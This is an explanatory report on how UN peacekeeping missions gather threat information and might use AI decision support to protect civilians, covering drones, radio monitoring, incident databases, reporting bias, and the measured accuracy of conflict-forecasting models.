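# Oversight of AI decision support in UN peacekeeping and civilian protection

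## How UN missions decide when and how to protect civilians

In peacekeeping, the United Nations sends soldiers, police officers and civilian staff from many countries into places at war, or recently at war, to limit violence while a political settlement takes shape. More than two million people have served in such missions since 1948, and more than 4,400 have died, according to UN News (2025). In the largest missions today, a central task is the protection of civilians (POC), which means using political, police or military means to prevent or stop physical violence against them. A mission has to find out who is in danger, judge how serious the danger is and choose a response, usually with too few people. Artificial intelligence (AI) is starting to be used in the early part of that work, where staff search radio broadcasts, aerial images and incident reports for signs of an attack. The consequences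 of an error at this stage depend on what the mission does with a warning.

### The principles and the mandate

Every mission works under three principles: the consent of the parties, impartiality, and no use of force except in self-defence or in defence of the mandate. Member states restated these principles in the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026). Consent mainly means the agreement of the host State, the country whose government has accepted the mission on its territory. An impartial mission holds all sides to the same standard and may act against a side that breaks it. Defence of the mandate becomes a wide exception to the rule on force when the mandate is to protect other people.

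The Security Council first gave a peacekeeping mission a mandate to protect civilians in 1999, in Sierra Leone. Operational guidance followed in 2010 and a formal policy in 2015. The current version, the UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Protection of Civilians in United Nations Peacekeeping* (2023), binds all civilian and uniformed UN personnel in missions with a protection mandate. It defines the mandate as coordinated activity by every part of a mission to prevent, deter or respond to threats of physical violence against civilians, using all necessary means, including deadly force. The duty applies only within the mission's capabilities and areas of deployment.

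The host State keeps the primary responsibility to protect people on its territory. A mission supports it where it can, and may act alone when the government is unable or unwilling to protect civilians, or when government forces are themselves the danger. The UN Department of Peace Operations acknowledges that a robust response to the host State's own troops may exceed what the mission can do, put peacekeepers at risk and damage the government's consent to the mission. It still tells missions to be ready to intervene physically when political pressure fails, and says that the principles of peacekeeping can never excuse a failure to protect civilians.

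The definition of a threat covers killing, rape, abduction, forced displacement, starvation and pillage by anyone, and ranges from violence already under way to violence with a "realistic potential" to occur. Unless the Council's resolution for a mission says otherwise, the threat need not be imminent. Twenty-three years after the first mandate, Gilder argued in *The UN and the Protection of Civilians* that the UN's frameworks do not help to determine which legal standards apply, and that the protection of civilians risks losing political support as a result. The definition also attaches no probability to "realistic potential", so someone has to choose the cut-off for any model that flags threats.

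### What a mission can do about a threat

The UN Department of Peace Operations sorts the possible responses into three tiers. Tier I is dialogue and engagement, which includes talking to people who may be about to attack, mediating between communities, pressing the government to send its own forces, and using public messaging to change behaviour or counter hate speech. Tier II is physical protection, which ranges from visible patrols to placing troops between attackers and civilians to using deadly force. Tier III is the slow work of building a protective environment, such as disarmament programmes and support for courts and police. No tier ranks above another, and a mission can use all three at once.

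The policy also divides the work into four phases: prevention, when staff have identified no clear threat; pre-emption, when they expect an attack; response, when violence is imminent or has begun; and consolidation, when it is dying down. AI threat assessment, which uses a model to estimate where, when or from whom an attack on civilians may come, applies mostly to pre-emption. The International Peace Institute in New York (IPI, 2023) noted that researchers have studied new technology more for early warning than for any other part of protection work.

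UN missions protect civilians through both dialogue and physical protection, as two cases from 2025 show. In June, the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo facilitated a dialogue in Ituri province, led by the provincial authorities, at which six armed groups signed an undertaking to cease hostilities and respect international humanitarian law, according to the Secretary-General's report *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (United Nations, 2025). In August, the mission in South Sudan was physically protecting around 37,000 people at a site within its base in Malakal, according to *Protection of Civilians (PoC)*, a page from ZIF, the German centre for peace operations. Even when troops confront an attacker, the UN training material *Protection of Civilians* (2026) teaches them to escalate gradually, from visible presence to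 non-deadly force and then to deadly force.

Decision-support software therefore differs from the weapons that dominate public debate about military AI. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target with no further human decision. Decision support informs or ranks choices that a person then makes, and in a peacekeeping mission that person is usually deciding whether to send a patrol, send an envoy or issue a public warning. Under the principles, missions hold force in reserve, and under the policy they are meant to engage politically before a threat becomes imminent. A bad assessment could still contribute to the use of force, because Tier II also permits operations to "neutralise" the source of a concrete threat. But the typical mistake is sending a patrol to the wrong place. This kills nobody directly, and the people who suffer are in the village that the patrol did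 not visit, so the error is much harder to see than a misdirected missile.

### Who decides

Formal authority starts with the Security Council, which writes the mandate and provides overall political direction. In the field, the head of mission, usually a civilian titled Special Representative of the Secretary-General, has ultimate responsibility for protection and decides how to divide resources between competing priorities. The force commander leads the soldiers and can order preventive measures or a response to an alert. A police commissioner has the same role for the police. Sector commanders rank below the force commander, followed by the commanders of the national contingents. The contingent commanders must make sure their troops understand the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when they may use force.

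A contingent commander also answers to the troop-contributing country, the state that lends the soldiers and keeps disciplinary and criminal authority over them. Commanders may consult their governments before taking a risk the force commander has asked them to take, and some governments set conditions on where their troops may go or what they may do. The United Nations committee report stresses the need for unity of command, but the UN has limited means to enforce it. The UN Department of Peace Operations acknowledges that the organisation's performance system does not appraise members of national contingents. UN commanders instead evaluate the units and report problems to headquarters in New York.

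Civilian staff supply most of the advice. The POC adviser, whose post should be in the office of the head of mission, keeps the leadership informed of threats and possible responses. Human rights officers document violations. Civil affairs staff and community liaison assistants talk to local people and pick up early signs of trouble. Heads of field offices combine this information locally and refer problems they cannot handle to a higher level.

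The Joint Operations Centre (JOC) and the Joint Mission Analysis Centre (JMAC) process the resulting reports for mission leaders. The JOC gathers current reports, keeps the incident database (SAGE in most missions), sends urgent "flash" reports on serious incidents, and becomes the crisis centre during an attack. The JMAC looks further ahead, producing trend analyses, scenarios, profiles of armed actors and risk maps, and must protect its sources. Neither office commands troops, though in some missions the JOC coordinates operations that combine civilian, police and military staff. At least every three months, the mission's protection coordination body also sends mission leaders and UN headquarters a forward-looking threat assessment, which the policy says should be "data-driven".

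In an invented example, a liaison assistant in a market town hears that armed men have told traders to leave before the weekend. The field office compares this with what patrols have seen, the JOC records it and alerts mission headquarters, and a JMAC analyst judges whether it fits a pattern. The POC adviser sets out the options. The force commander orders a patrol, which leaves if the nearest contingent has vehicles, fuel and a commander willing to go. The mission could use an AI model at several points in this sequence, to summarise the report, rank it against others or forecast where the armed men will go next. After that, people further up the chain may see only the model's output and not the liaison assistant's original report.

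### Four kinds of harmful error

A missed attack is an attack on civilians that the system gave no warning of, and it is the failure people remember. The UN Department of Peace Operations requires an inquiry or after-action review when a mission "knew or should have known" of an imminent threat and failed to respond within its capabilities. When the system gave no warning, it is harder to decide what the mission should have known.

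A false alarm is a warning of an attack that would not have happened even if the mission had done nothing. Missions cannot protect everyone, so under the policy they must prioritise the threats with the greatest potential impact on civilians or the greatest destabilising effect. False alarms distort that ranking and divert patrols from people in real danger. Officers who receive enough of them also learn to disregard warnings. False alarms are hard to count because, when no attack follows a patrol, the warning may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the attackers.

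Misidentifying the perpetrator can do harm even when the time and place are right, because the response depends on who is behind the threat. If the threat comes from government soldiers, the policy calls for early political engagement at the highest levels. If it comes from an armed group, the mission may negotiate or plan a joint operation with the national army. A system that wrongly attributes an attack by soldiers to rebels could therefore lead a mission to share its plans with the attackers. The opposite mistake results in a false accusation against the government, whose consent the mission needs to stay in the country.

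The last kind of error is exposing a source. People who speak to peacekeepers risk reprisals, which PAX (2023), a Dutch peace organisation, listed among the harms that missions can cause. The policy requires confidentiality for any information that could identify a source. Even an accurate assessment can cause this harm if it shows an armed group that the mission's information could have come from only one person.

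Reducing one of these errors can increase another. A mission that lowers its threshold for warnings misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and one that gathers more testimony to identify the right perpetrator puts more witnesses at risk.

### Fewer people and less money

Missions now face these choices with far fewer staff. In October 2025 the Secretary-General counted over 61,000 peacekeepers from 117 countries in 11 missions. *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025* (Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn, 2026), a fact sheet from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, counted about 51,000 at the end of December, also in 11 missions: 43,688 military personnel, 4,552 police and 2,747 civilians. The SIPRI count leaves out locally hired staff, and the two totals may follow different rules, so the difference between them doesn't measure the cuts. Nearly three quarters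 of the 51,000 served in three missions, in the Central African Republic, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The immediate cause was a cash shortage. Member states owe fixed contributions, but several large contributors paid late or not at all. In July 2025 peacekeeping was $2 billion short, more than 35 percent of the previous year's $5.6 billion budget. The UN cut mission spending by 15 percent, which Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn equate with cutting uniformed personnel by around 25 percent, along with significant cuts in civilian staff. By December the headcount of all UN peace operations, including the smaller political missions, was 18 percent lower than a year before. It will fall further because the Security Council has decided to end the mandate of the force in Lebanon on 31 December 2026. That force still had 8,020 people at the end of 2025.

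Approved budgets have also fallen. The General Assembly approved $5.38 billion for the year from July 2025, according to Mishra's (2025) *General Assembly approves $5.4 billion UN peacekeeping budget for 2025-2026*. For 2026–27, the Secretary-General asked for $5.23 billion, according to the United Nations' *Resuming Session ‘Under Considerable Strain’ of Ongoing UN Liquidity Crisis*, and member states agreed on $5.1 billion. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis* calls this a drop of 10 percent. The drop from $5.38 billion is closer to 5 percent, so the UN is presumably comparing the new budget with a later, higher figure for 2025–26.

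An approved budget is only permission to spend. Until this year, the UN also had to credit unspent money back to member states even when the money had never arrived. The General Assembly suspended that rule in June 2026 for a four-year trial. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the change keeps the UN afloat but does not fix the problem. He expected the United States to end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears if it paid nothing more. In September, a senior US official said that more than a quarter of peacekeepers worldwide were going home, according to IANS's *US touts $1 billion in UN cuts* (2026). The official gave no breakdown by mission, so it is unclear how much of this comes on top of the 2025 reductions. The UN's separate regular budget, which pays for political and human rights work among other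 things, has also shrunk. The 2026 version largely follows a proposal to cut staffing by nearly 19 percent (UN News, 2025).

The cuts make software more attractive for threat assessment, because a mission with fewer patrols has more reason to care where it sends each one, and an office that has lost analysts could use software to read every incident report. But analysts, along with POC advisers, human rights officers and liaison assistants, are also the people best placed to notice when the software has misread a report. The published headcounts do not separate these jobs from other civilian posts, so nobody outside the UN can say how much of the capacity for checking has gone.

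## How missions collect and record information about threats

Mission staff may learn of a threat to civilians from a patrol, a phone call, a radio broadcast or an aerial image, and must then record it where colleagues can find it. The UN calls this work peacekeeping-intelligence, which means acquiring and analysing information to keep UN personnel safe and guide the protection of civilians. Some member states distrusted the word "intelligence", and the UN adopted its first policy on the subject only in 2017. Under the policy, as UN Peacekeeping summarises it, missions may not gather information clandestinely, must respect the sovereignty of the host State and its neighbours, and must stay independent of any national intelligence system. Missions therefore depend on sources they can use openly, all of which have gaps.

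### Drones over eastern Congo

The UN started flying its own surveillance drones in eastern Congo in December 2013. UN forces had briefly tried a small prototype in Haiti in 2007 (Kuele, *Eye in the Sky*, 2017), and European troops had brought drones to Congo and Chad, but no UN mission had run its own drone programme. Two earlier attempts in Congo, in 2006–07 and 2008–09, failed because the mission was reluctant and procurement was slow (Dorn and Webb, *Eyes in the Sky for Peacekeeping*, 2017). In November 2012, the M23 rebel group captured Goma, a major city in the east, despite the UN force there. The Security Council responded with a resolution that gave the mission a more aggressive mandate. According to the American Society of International Law, the resolution allowed the mission to hire drones to observe fighters and weapons crossing the eastern border. The mission soon used them to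 look for threats to civilians as well.

The UN paid the Italian company Selex ES €10 million a year to fly five Falco aircraft. The Falco is unarmed and can fly for 14 hours with a range of 150 kilometres, according to ADF's *The Democratic Republic of the Congo Serves as a Testing Ground* (2018). A circle of that radius around Goma covers about 70,000 square kilometres, equal to about 3 percent of Congo's area, and much of it lies in Rwanda and Uganda. The mission could move the aircraft, and once sent several across the country to Kinshasa for a tense election, but those aircraft could not monitor the east while they were there.

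Drones helped the mission most at night. Much of the smuggling and many of the atrocities happened after dark, when the mission had rarely flown because nobody could search for the crew of a crashed aircraft. On 26 April 2014 a drone's infrared camera picked up the body heat of 10 to 15 people on the Rwandan border, which helped the mission identify smuggling. In February of that year a drone had supplied images of a possible skirmish between a militia and the army. In May a crew on a training flight spotted a sinking boat on Lake Kivu and guided peacekeepers to 14 survivors. Hervé Ladsous, who then led UN peacekeeping, said that drones were effective for protecting civilians, and Dorn and Webb write that there were many other useful flights. But none of the flights they describe in detail prevented an attack on civilians.

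Infrared images can show that ten people are walking along a track at night, but usually not whether they are rebels, soldiers or traders. Sarfati (2023), in *New Technologies and the Protection of Civilians in UN Peace Operations*, reports that dense forest can prevent drones from capturing useful images. ADF claims that the Falco's sensors can detect body heat through heavy cloud or a forest canopy, but this is less plausible because thick cloud and leaves block most of the infrared radiation that such cameras pick up.

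The mission was shorter of staff than of aircraft. It had about half a dozen people in its drone cell and 15 in its JMAC, where a similar American operation would have had several hundred. Dorn and Webb conclude that the UN had too few people to analyse the images it was collecting. Software that picks out vehicles or burnt houses would help, but someone would still have to check the results.

Two of the five drones crashed in the first year. In January 2014 one veered off the runway at Goma, apparently after a hard landing, and needed only minor repairs, according to Shephard Media's *UN Falco crashes in Congo*. In October another crashed three kilometres north of the city, shortly after take-off. According to sUAS News' *U.N. Surveillance Drone Crashes in Eastern DR Congo* (2014), a mission spokesman told AFP that it had landed in an uninhabited area and caused no injuries or damage. But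 O'Grady's *How a U.N. Drone Crashed in Congo and Was Promptly Forgotten* (2015) reported that the drone had burned in farmland, that its engine had spent months in a resident's home, and that debris still lay in a field whose owner could no longer afford to farm. UN officials had visited the site and promised to pay for the lost crop. Dorn and Webb, who rely on O'Grady's reporting for this, write that the payment did not come and that the wreck stayed there for eight months.

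### Satellite images and radio broadcasts

Satellites cover places that neither drones nor patrols can reach. The UN Satellite Centre supplies images and analysis to the whole UN system. Investigators have used satellite images to map the boundaries of conflicts, find mass graves and gather evidence of crimes. Challenges Forum's *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025) also mentions a project in South Sudan that maps where floods have displaced people and where violence has followed. Sarfati suggests that missions could watch for changes in vegetation, because herders who lose their usual pasture take new routes, which can bring them into conflict with farmers.

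A satellite passes over a given place at set times, and ordinary cameras cannot see through cloud, so an image is much more likely to show a burnt village than the men on their way to burn it. Commercial images cost money and need trained analysts. For early warning, satellite images are probably most useful for showing which districts need more attention over the coming months.

Radio can give some idea of what people intend. In Mali, where most people get their information from talk radio, the UN mission set up a project with German and Dutch support to monitor local stations. Speech-recognition software from a UN laboratory in Kampala transcribed programmes in local languages, and staff searched the transcripts for keywords, including ones that could indicate hate speech. The mission closed in 2023, but the UN now has a platform called Unite Wave, which records radio broadcasts in several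 languages, transcribes and translates them, and helps staff analyse the results. According to the Challenges Forum, it supports the missions in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Lebanon.

Unite Wave is one of the clearest cases of AI already in use at the start of the protection chain. It lets a small team follow far more stations than its members could listen to. But mistakes at each step of the process carry over to the next. The software may mishear a place name, the translation may lose the threat that local listeners would recognise in an insult, and a keyword search will miss a euphemism that is not on its list. Sarfati warns that many African languages have too little digital text for this kind of analysis to work well. The Challenges Forum counts Unite Wave among the "early successes" but gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much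 the translations miss. A group planning a surprise raid also has no reason to mention it on air, so broadcasts are better evidence of rising hostility towards a community than of the date of an attack.

Missions have tried similar monitoring of social media, with less success. The tools rarely locate a threat precisely enough to send a patrol, and none of those Sarfati examined could monitor WhatsApp, which carries much of the hate speech and false information in many of these countries. In 2023, missions mostly used the tools to analyse past events.

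### Community alert networks

A community alert network gives people in exposed villages a number to call when they see armed men or hear of a planned attack. A community liaison assistant who speaks the local language takes the call, asks questions and passes the information to the nearest troops and the field office. The former mission in Darfur ran such a network. Duursma and Karlsrud, who have studied early warning in peacekeeping, list it alongside other tools that depend on staff judgement, such as a risk assessment framework in Congo and a "Flashpoint Matrix" in the Central African Republic. They consider some of these tools very good but want missions to add statistical ones.

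A caller can report details that a camera can't capture, such as which dialect the men spoke, whose cousin leads them and what they said they would do. The liaison assistant may also know whether the caller has been right before. The network misses villages without phone coverage and people who don't trust the mission or are afraid to be seen calling it. Some callers will exaggerate to get a patrol, or accuse a rival. The equipment is cheap compared with a drone contract, but the network needs experienced local staff, and armed groups may punish callers.

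It is hard to say how well such alerts work. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on peacekeeping states that the mission in Congo responded to 832 early-warning alerts in two eastern provinces, but it doesn't give the number of alerts received, how many came from villagers, or how many were correct. According to the UN committee report, member states in 2026 encouraged missions to provide enough language assistants and, where necessary, technical means of simultaneous translation. They said to do this "within existing resources", so a mission that has lost staff may well turn to the software first. Software can translate a caller's words, but it can't judge from experience whether the caller is reliable.

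### The intelligence unit in Mali

The UN's most ambitious attempt to get more analysts was in Mali, where the mission had an All Sources Information Fusion Unit (ASIFU) from 2014 to 2017. Fusion means comparing information from different kinds of source about the same people or events. The Netherlands and Norway started the unit with five other countries. The European contributors brought drones, reconnaissance troops, specialist analysts and databases, and the mission gained more than 300 intelligence personnel, including a Dutch special forces company. Besides the movements of armed groups, ASIFU was to analyse smuggling, ethnic and tribal tensions, and corruption, according to the official description quoted in *UN Peacekeeping Intelligence*.

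In *ASIFU*, the Dutch colonel van Dalen (2015) judged the unit a success because people inside and outside the mission praised its reports. Rietjens and Dorn (2017) are more critical, and much of their criticism concerns how the unit fitted into the rest of the mission. Both judgements can be right, because only people who received the reports could praise them.

ASIFU followed NATO procedures, and its staff used classified NATO databases and a Dutch military network that most of the mission could not use. Most of the force consisted of African soldiers, who knew more of the local languages and culture than the Europeans did. In 2014 Ladsous persuaded the president of neighbouring Mauritania to offer two intelligence officers, and only later realised that they could not join ASIFU because it held information and equipment reserved for NATO countries. So the unit could not hire people whose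 local knowledge might have corrected its analysis, and it had trouble sharing that analysis with the troops who patrolled the villages.

Even readers with access to ASIFU's reports did not always want them. Its units wrote comprehensive, long-term reports, while the mission's military leaders cared more about current security threats. *Employing comprehensive intelligence*, a study of the same mission, concludes that the broad scope overloaded sensors and analysts. ASIFU's work also overlapped with that of the JMAC, which had far fewer people and resented the newcomer. *Inequality hampers intelligence gathering in Mali*, a policy brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, found that European and African forces did not trust each other enough to share intelligence properly.

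ASIFU would have struggled to satisfy the 2017 policy's requirement of independence from national intelligence systems. Missions have since put more effort into coordinating the offices they already have. In Lebanon, for example, representatives of all parts of the mission meet to agree on threat assessments for its leaders, according to the United Nations' *8th A4P+ Progress Report* (2026). But the problem of access could easily return with AI. If a contributing country supplied a good model on a network that only its own officers could use, a liaison assistant who spotted a mistake in the output could not correct it.

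### From a report to a database entry

In 2014 an expert panel told the UN that peacekeeping suffered from "data sclerosis", meaning that staff could not easily find, compare or map what their missions already knew (United Nations, *Performance Peacekeeping*, 2015). In 2015 the UN began to introduce the Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise (SAGE), a web-based database in which staff record each incident's place and category in a standard form instead of describing it in free text. By 2023 almost every mission used it, except those in Lebanon and Western Sahara.

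In the earlier example, a liaison assistant hears that armed men want the traders gone before the weekend. NUPI's *Predictive peacekeeping* explains that soldiers, police officers and civilian staff may all log incidents. The field office can therefore enter the report itself or send it to the JOC. Whoever makes the entry has to choose a category. CIPS's *What Are the Benefits and Pitfalls of ‘Data-Driven’ Peacekeeping?* (2020) gives armed attacks, troop movements, abductions and protests as examples, and Sarfati adds tension between communities. The warning to the traders fits none of these well. One officer might record a troop movement, another might record tension between communities, and a third might make no entry because nothing has happened yet.

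The person making the entry also has to describe who is involved, but Sarfati found that missions often had no standard definitions of a civilian, a type of incident or a type of perpetrator. If a herder with a rifle dies defending his cattle, one office may record a dead civilian and another a dead fighter. One may blame a named militia where another writes "unidentified armed men". Each choice is defensible, but an analyst's totals will depend partly on which office made each entry. A patrol that hears about the same threat in the market may also log it separately, so that it is counted twice.

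Someone should catch these problems before the entry goes into a map or a briefing. In many missions the JOC tries to corroborate reports, approve them and resolve conflicts between them, but the UN has no common system for this. In Congo, staff were logging hundreds of incidents a day in 2023, and one officer managed the data. Even at 200 entries in a ten-hour day, that officer would have three minutes for each, enough to notice a missing date or a village in the wrong province, but not to call the field office and ask how the liaison assistant knows.

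The UN mission in Mali set up an informal committee in which all parts of the mission jointly reviewed, verified and approved the data. Sarfati reports that the work was extremely time-consuming and that the committee still needed a clear set of categories and instructions for users. Such a careful review suits a quarterly analysis of trends, but it is much less useful when a threat is only days away.

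Once an entry is in SAGE, staff with access can see it on a map or in a dashboard, a page of charts that updates automatically. The Mali mission's protection dashboard drew new data from SAGE three times a day. Mission staff used it, for example, to check whether incidents against civilians increased when one contingent replaced another, and found no such link. But some staff have trouble accessing SAGE, and others do not know how to use it well. Human rights officers record violations in a separate database with stricter reporting standards, and no protocol specified which of their findings should go into SAGE, or how often. They have good reason to protect witnesses, but under this arrangement some of a mission's most carefully verified information may be missing from the database that an AI model would most likely use.

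### Where Unite Aware stands in 2026

Unite Aware is the UN's attempt to bring these scattered records together in one interface. It keeps SAGE for logging incidents and adds maps, dashboards, and tools for planning and tracking patrols. An analyst could see on a single map where attacks took place and where patrols went. The platform works only if staff enter the data, and one UN official told Sarfati that it is "everything around it which would make it work."

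The roll-out has been slow. The United Nations launched the platform in February 2017 and describes its trial in the Central African Republic in 2018–19 as successful. According to Sarfati's interviews, however, staff there had too little training and no dedicated resources, and found it hard to fit the system into their work. The UN then introduced it in Cyprus with more support, trained staff at several levels, and returned to the Central African Republic. UNFICYP, the UN mission in Cyprus, reports that the UN's project team eventually handed the platform over to the mission's own staff.

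By October 2025, three missions had the Unite Aware platform. The mission in Cyprus used it every day and had connected it to cameras in the buffer zone. In the Central African Republic, staff used new functions to plan and track patrols, though the United Nations project page still listed the work there as ongoing. In South Sudan, the work focused on planning patrols and getting national authorities to approve them. This two-year phase had a budget of $876,376, compared with €10 million a year for the Congo drones. The platform seems most firmly established in Cyprus, where the mission lacks the kind of mandate to protect civilians that the missions in Congo and South Sudan have.

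The UN planned to introduce Unite Aware in Kosovo, Abyei and Western Sahara by the end of 2025. The United Nations' *Enhancing Situational Awareness in UN Peacekeeping (Phase 2)* lists four more missions for 2026: Congo, the Golan Heights, and the observer missions in the Middle East and in India and Pakistan. On that schedule, ten of the eleven missions would have the platform by the end of 2026, all except the one in Lebanon, which is about to close. But so far the UN has reported its use only in Cyprus, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. Congo is the most important gap. Sarfati mentioned a pilot there in 2023, yet the UN's 2026 plan still includes it among the missions where the platform has to be introduced. The observers in India and Pakistan built their own mapping tool during the fighting of 2025, with help from a UN technology centre.

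### Why places with peacekeepers look more dangerous

The most awkward flaw in these records is that they are more complete near a mission's own bases, because people mostly report incidents where there is someone to report them to. Better software would not remove this problem, which statisticians call selection bias because the way cases enter the data makes them unrepresentative.

A mission can hear about a much larger share of attacks in areas where it has a presence. In an invented example, it hears of 80 percent of the attacks in a northern district with a UN base and a liaison assistant, but only 20 percent in a southern district with neither.

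| District | Attacks in a month | Share the mission hears of | Entries in SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, with a base | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| South, without a base | 30 | 20% | 6 |

The south is one and a half times as violent as the north, but in the database the north looks almost three times as dangerous. An officer who sends the next patrol to the district with the most entries will send it north. If the patrol deters two attacks there, reducing the real number from 20 to 18, but also raises the share of attacks the mission hears about to 90 percent, SAGE will again show 16 entries and the patrol will seem to have had no effect.

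The reverse can happen when a base closes. If attacks in the north rise to 25 but the mission now hears of only 20 percent of them, the count drops from 16 to 5 and the district seems to have become peaceful. Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the UN's head of peacekeeping, has said that closed bases and reduced air support are already weakening missions' awareness of their surroundings, according to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping missions under strain as funding cuts and new threats grow* (2026). Analysts who see fewer entries from such areas will need to check whether violence has fallen or the reports have stopped.

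Nobody knows the reporting rates, so the mission can't correct the figures by dividing 16 by 0.8 and 6 by 0.2. Lisa Hultman, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, recommends in ZIF's *100 Voices on Technology & Peace Operations* that analysts also use data collected regardless of where the UN is present, such as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which draws on news articles and human rights reports. These sources have gaps too, since journalists also struggle to reach remote villages, but the gaps are less closely tied to where the UN has bases.

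Hultman also cites a study that found that missions send troops towards places where rebels attack civilians, but found no such pattern for attacks by government forces. If that holds generally, SAGE will tend to contain more complete records of rebel violence than of government violence. A model trained on those records could then underestimate the danger from the host State's soldiers, even if every entry were accurate.

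## How AI models assess threats, and how often they err

A mission can use AI models to forecast where violence will occur, detect things in images or audio, or summarise reports. The evidence on how well they work is uneven. Researchers have tested conflict forecasts against real events for years and publish the scores, but the Challenges Forum's account of Unite Wave, a radio tool that several missions already use, includes no error rates.

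### Forecasts, detections and summaries

A forecasting model uses records of past incidents, usually together with data on population, geography and politics, to produce a number for each area and period, such as the probability of an attack in a district next month. To test the model, researchers train it on data up to a certain date and compare its forecasts for later months with the incidents recorded in those months. If an attack went unreported, a forecast of calm counts as correct.

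A detection model takes an image or a recording and returns a label, such as "burnt building", or a transcript. To test an image model, testers label a set of images by hand, keep some out of the training data and count how many of those the model labels correctly. Errors usually arise when conditions differ from those in the training data. A model that learned to recognise burnt roofs in dry savannah may do badly over forest. Farmers who clear their fields with fire also leave marks that look like arson. Detection covers only past and present events, so an analyst still has to work out what may come next.

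A language model summarizes written reports or answers questions about them. Testers check each statement in the summary against the original reports and look for important omissions. This takes longer than checking a forecast and is less clear-cut, because two careful officers may disagree about which details mattered.

### The proposal from Darfur

The idea of using forecasts this way in peacekeeping goes back to a 2019 proposal by Allard Duursma and John Karlsrud, the latter of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI). They used data from the Joint Mission Analysis Centre (JMAC) in Darfur and interviews in New York, Mali and Sudan. They thought that systematic analysis of a mission's own records could help its leaders decide where to send troops to protect civilians, guide conflict prevention and anticipate threats to the mission itself. They also warned that it would take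 a lot of resources, that it would be worthwhile only if it led to early action, and that someone might identify informants from the data.

Duursma and Karlsrud use "predictive peacekeeping" to mean both forecasts and the changes in deployment that follow from them. Their later *Predict and prevent* argued that such tools were within reach because SAGE had given missions structured data. Scoring the danger to each village would go beyond the maps and patrol planning in Unite Aware. It is unclear whether any mission has done this, so the best evidence on how such a model would perform comes from public systems outside the UN.

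### A useful model that is usually wrong

In a hypothetical example, a mission is responsible for 500 localities, and armed groups attack 5 of them in a week. The mission's model has a recall of 80 percent, meaning it warns of 80 percent of attacks. Its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, meaning it also flags 5 percent of the localities that are not attacked.

| | Attacked | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
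| Flagged | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 470 | 471 |
| Total | 5 | 495 | 500 |

Precision is the share of warnings that correspond to real attacks. Here it is 4 out of 29, or 14 percent, so an officer who follows up every warning will find no attack about six times out of seven.

The model is still useful, but a fair test compares it with what the mission would do without it. If the mission spreads ten patrols over the flagged places, they will be in the right locality for about 1.4 of the five attacks, compared with 0.1 if they went to random localities. A sensible commander would not send patrols at random, though. If officers would reach one attack by returning to last week's trouble spots, the model would add only 0.4.

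Most false alarms arise because there are so many quiet localities. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, the model would flag only 5 quiet localities, precision would rise to about 44 percent, and ten patrols could visit every flagged locality. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5 percent but only one attack occurred that week, precision would fall to about 3 percent. The same model can therefore seem to get worse during a calm period, when officers are also most likely to lose patience with it.

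Overall accuracy, which a supplier might advertise, hides all of this. The model in the table classifies 474 of the 500 localities correctly, or 95 percent, but a model that never gave a warning would score 99 percent while missing every real threat.

### How good the public forecasts are

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which researchers in Oslo and Uppsala run, forecasts deaths in armed conflict by country and by grid cell. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes it as the leading benchmark in the field. Near the equator, each cell is about 55 kilometres across and covers some 3,000 square kilometres. An area that size can contain dozens of villages, so even a perfect forecast at this scale would be too coarse for deciding where to send a patrol.

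VIEWS has also organised competitions between forecasting teams. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on common measures, most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of violence in places that had been peaceful.

For the next competition, 13 teams submitted 24 entries. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also made similar forecasts for 2018 to 2023 so that the organisers could test the entries on more years. Teams could submit up to 1,000 possible values for each place and month instead of a single number. Hegre and colleagues wanted this range of values because an average can hide the risk that matters most. An average of 1.2 deaths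 could mean a 60 percent chance of two deaths or a 1 percent chance of 120.

A team from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich came first at the grid-cell level. Their model, described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), first estimates the probability that anyone will die in a cell in a given month, then estimates how many people would die if violence occurred. The data covered 13,110 cells in Africa and the Middle East, with about 100 possible predictors. In an average month of the training data, fewer than 0.4 percent of the cells had any deaths.

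The table compares the Munich model with three simple rules. The score measures how far the forecast probabilities were from the actual number of deaths. A lower score is better, zero is perfect, and scores can be compared only within the same year.

| Year | Munich model | No deaths anywhere | Last observed month continues | Past 12 months in the cell and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.386 | 0.147 |
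| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.144 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.457 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 9.750 | 0.250 |

In every year, the model was more accurate than a rule that assumed deaths would continue at the level of the last observed month. The rule's forecasts for 2023 were very far off, probably because the last month of available data was October 2022, during the war in northern Ethiopia. The rule carried that month's deaths into every month of 2023, although the warring parties had signed a peace agreement in November 2022.

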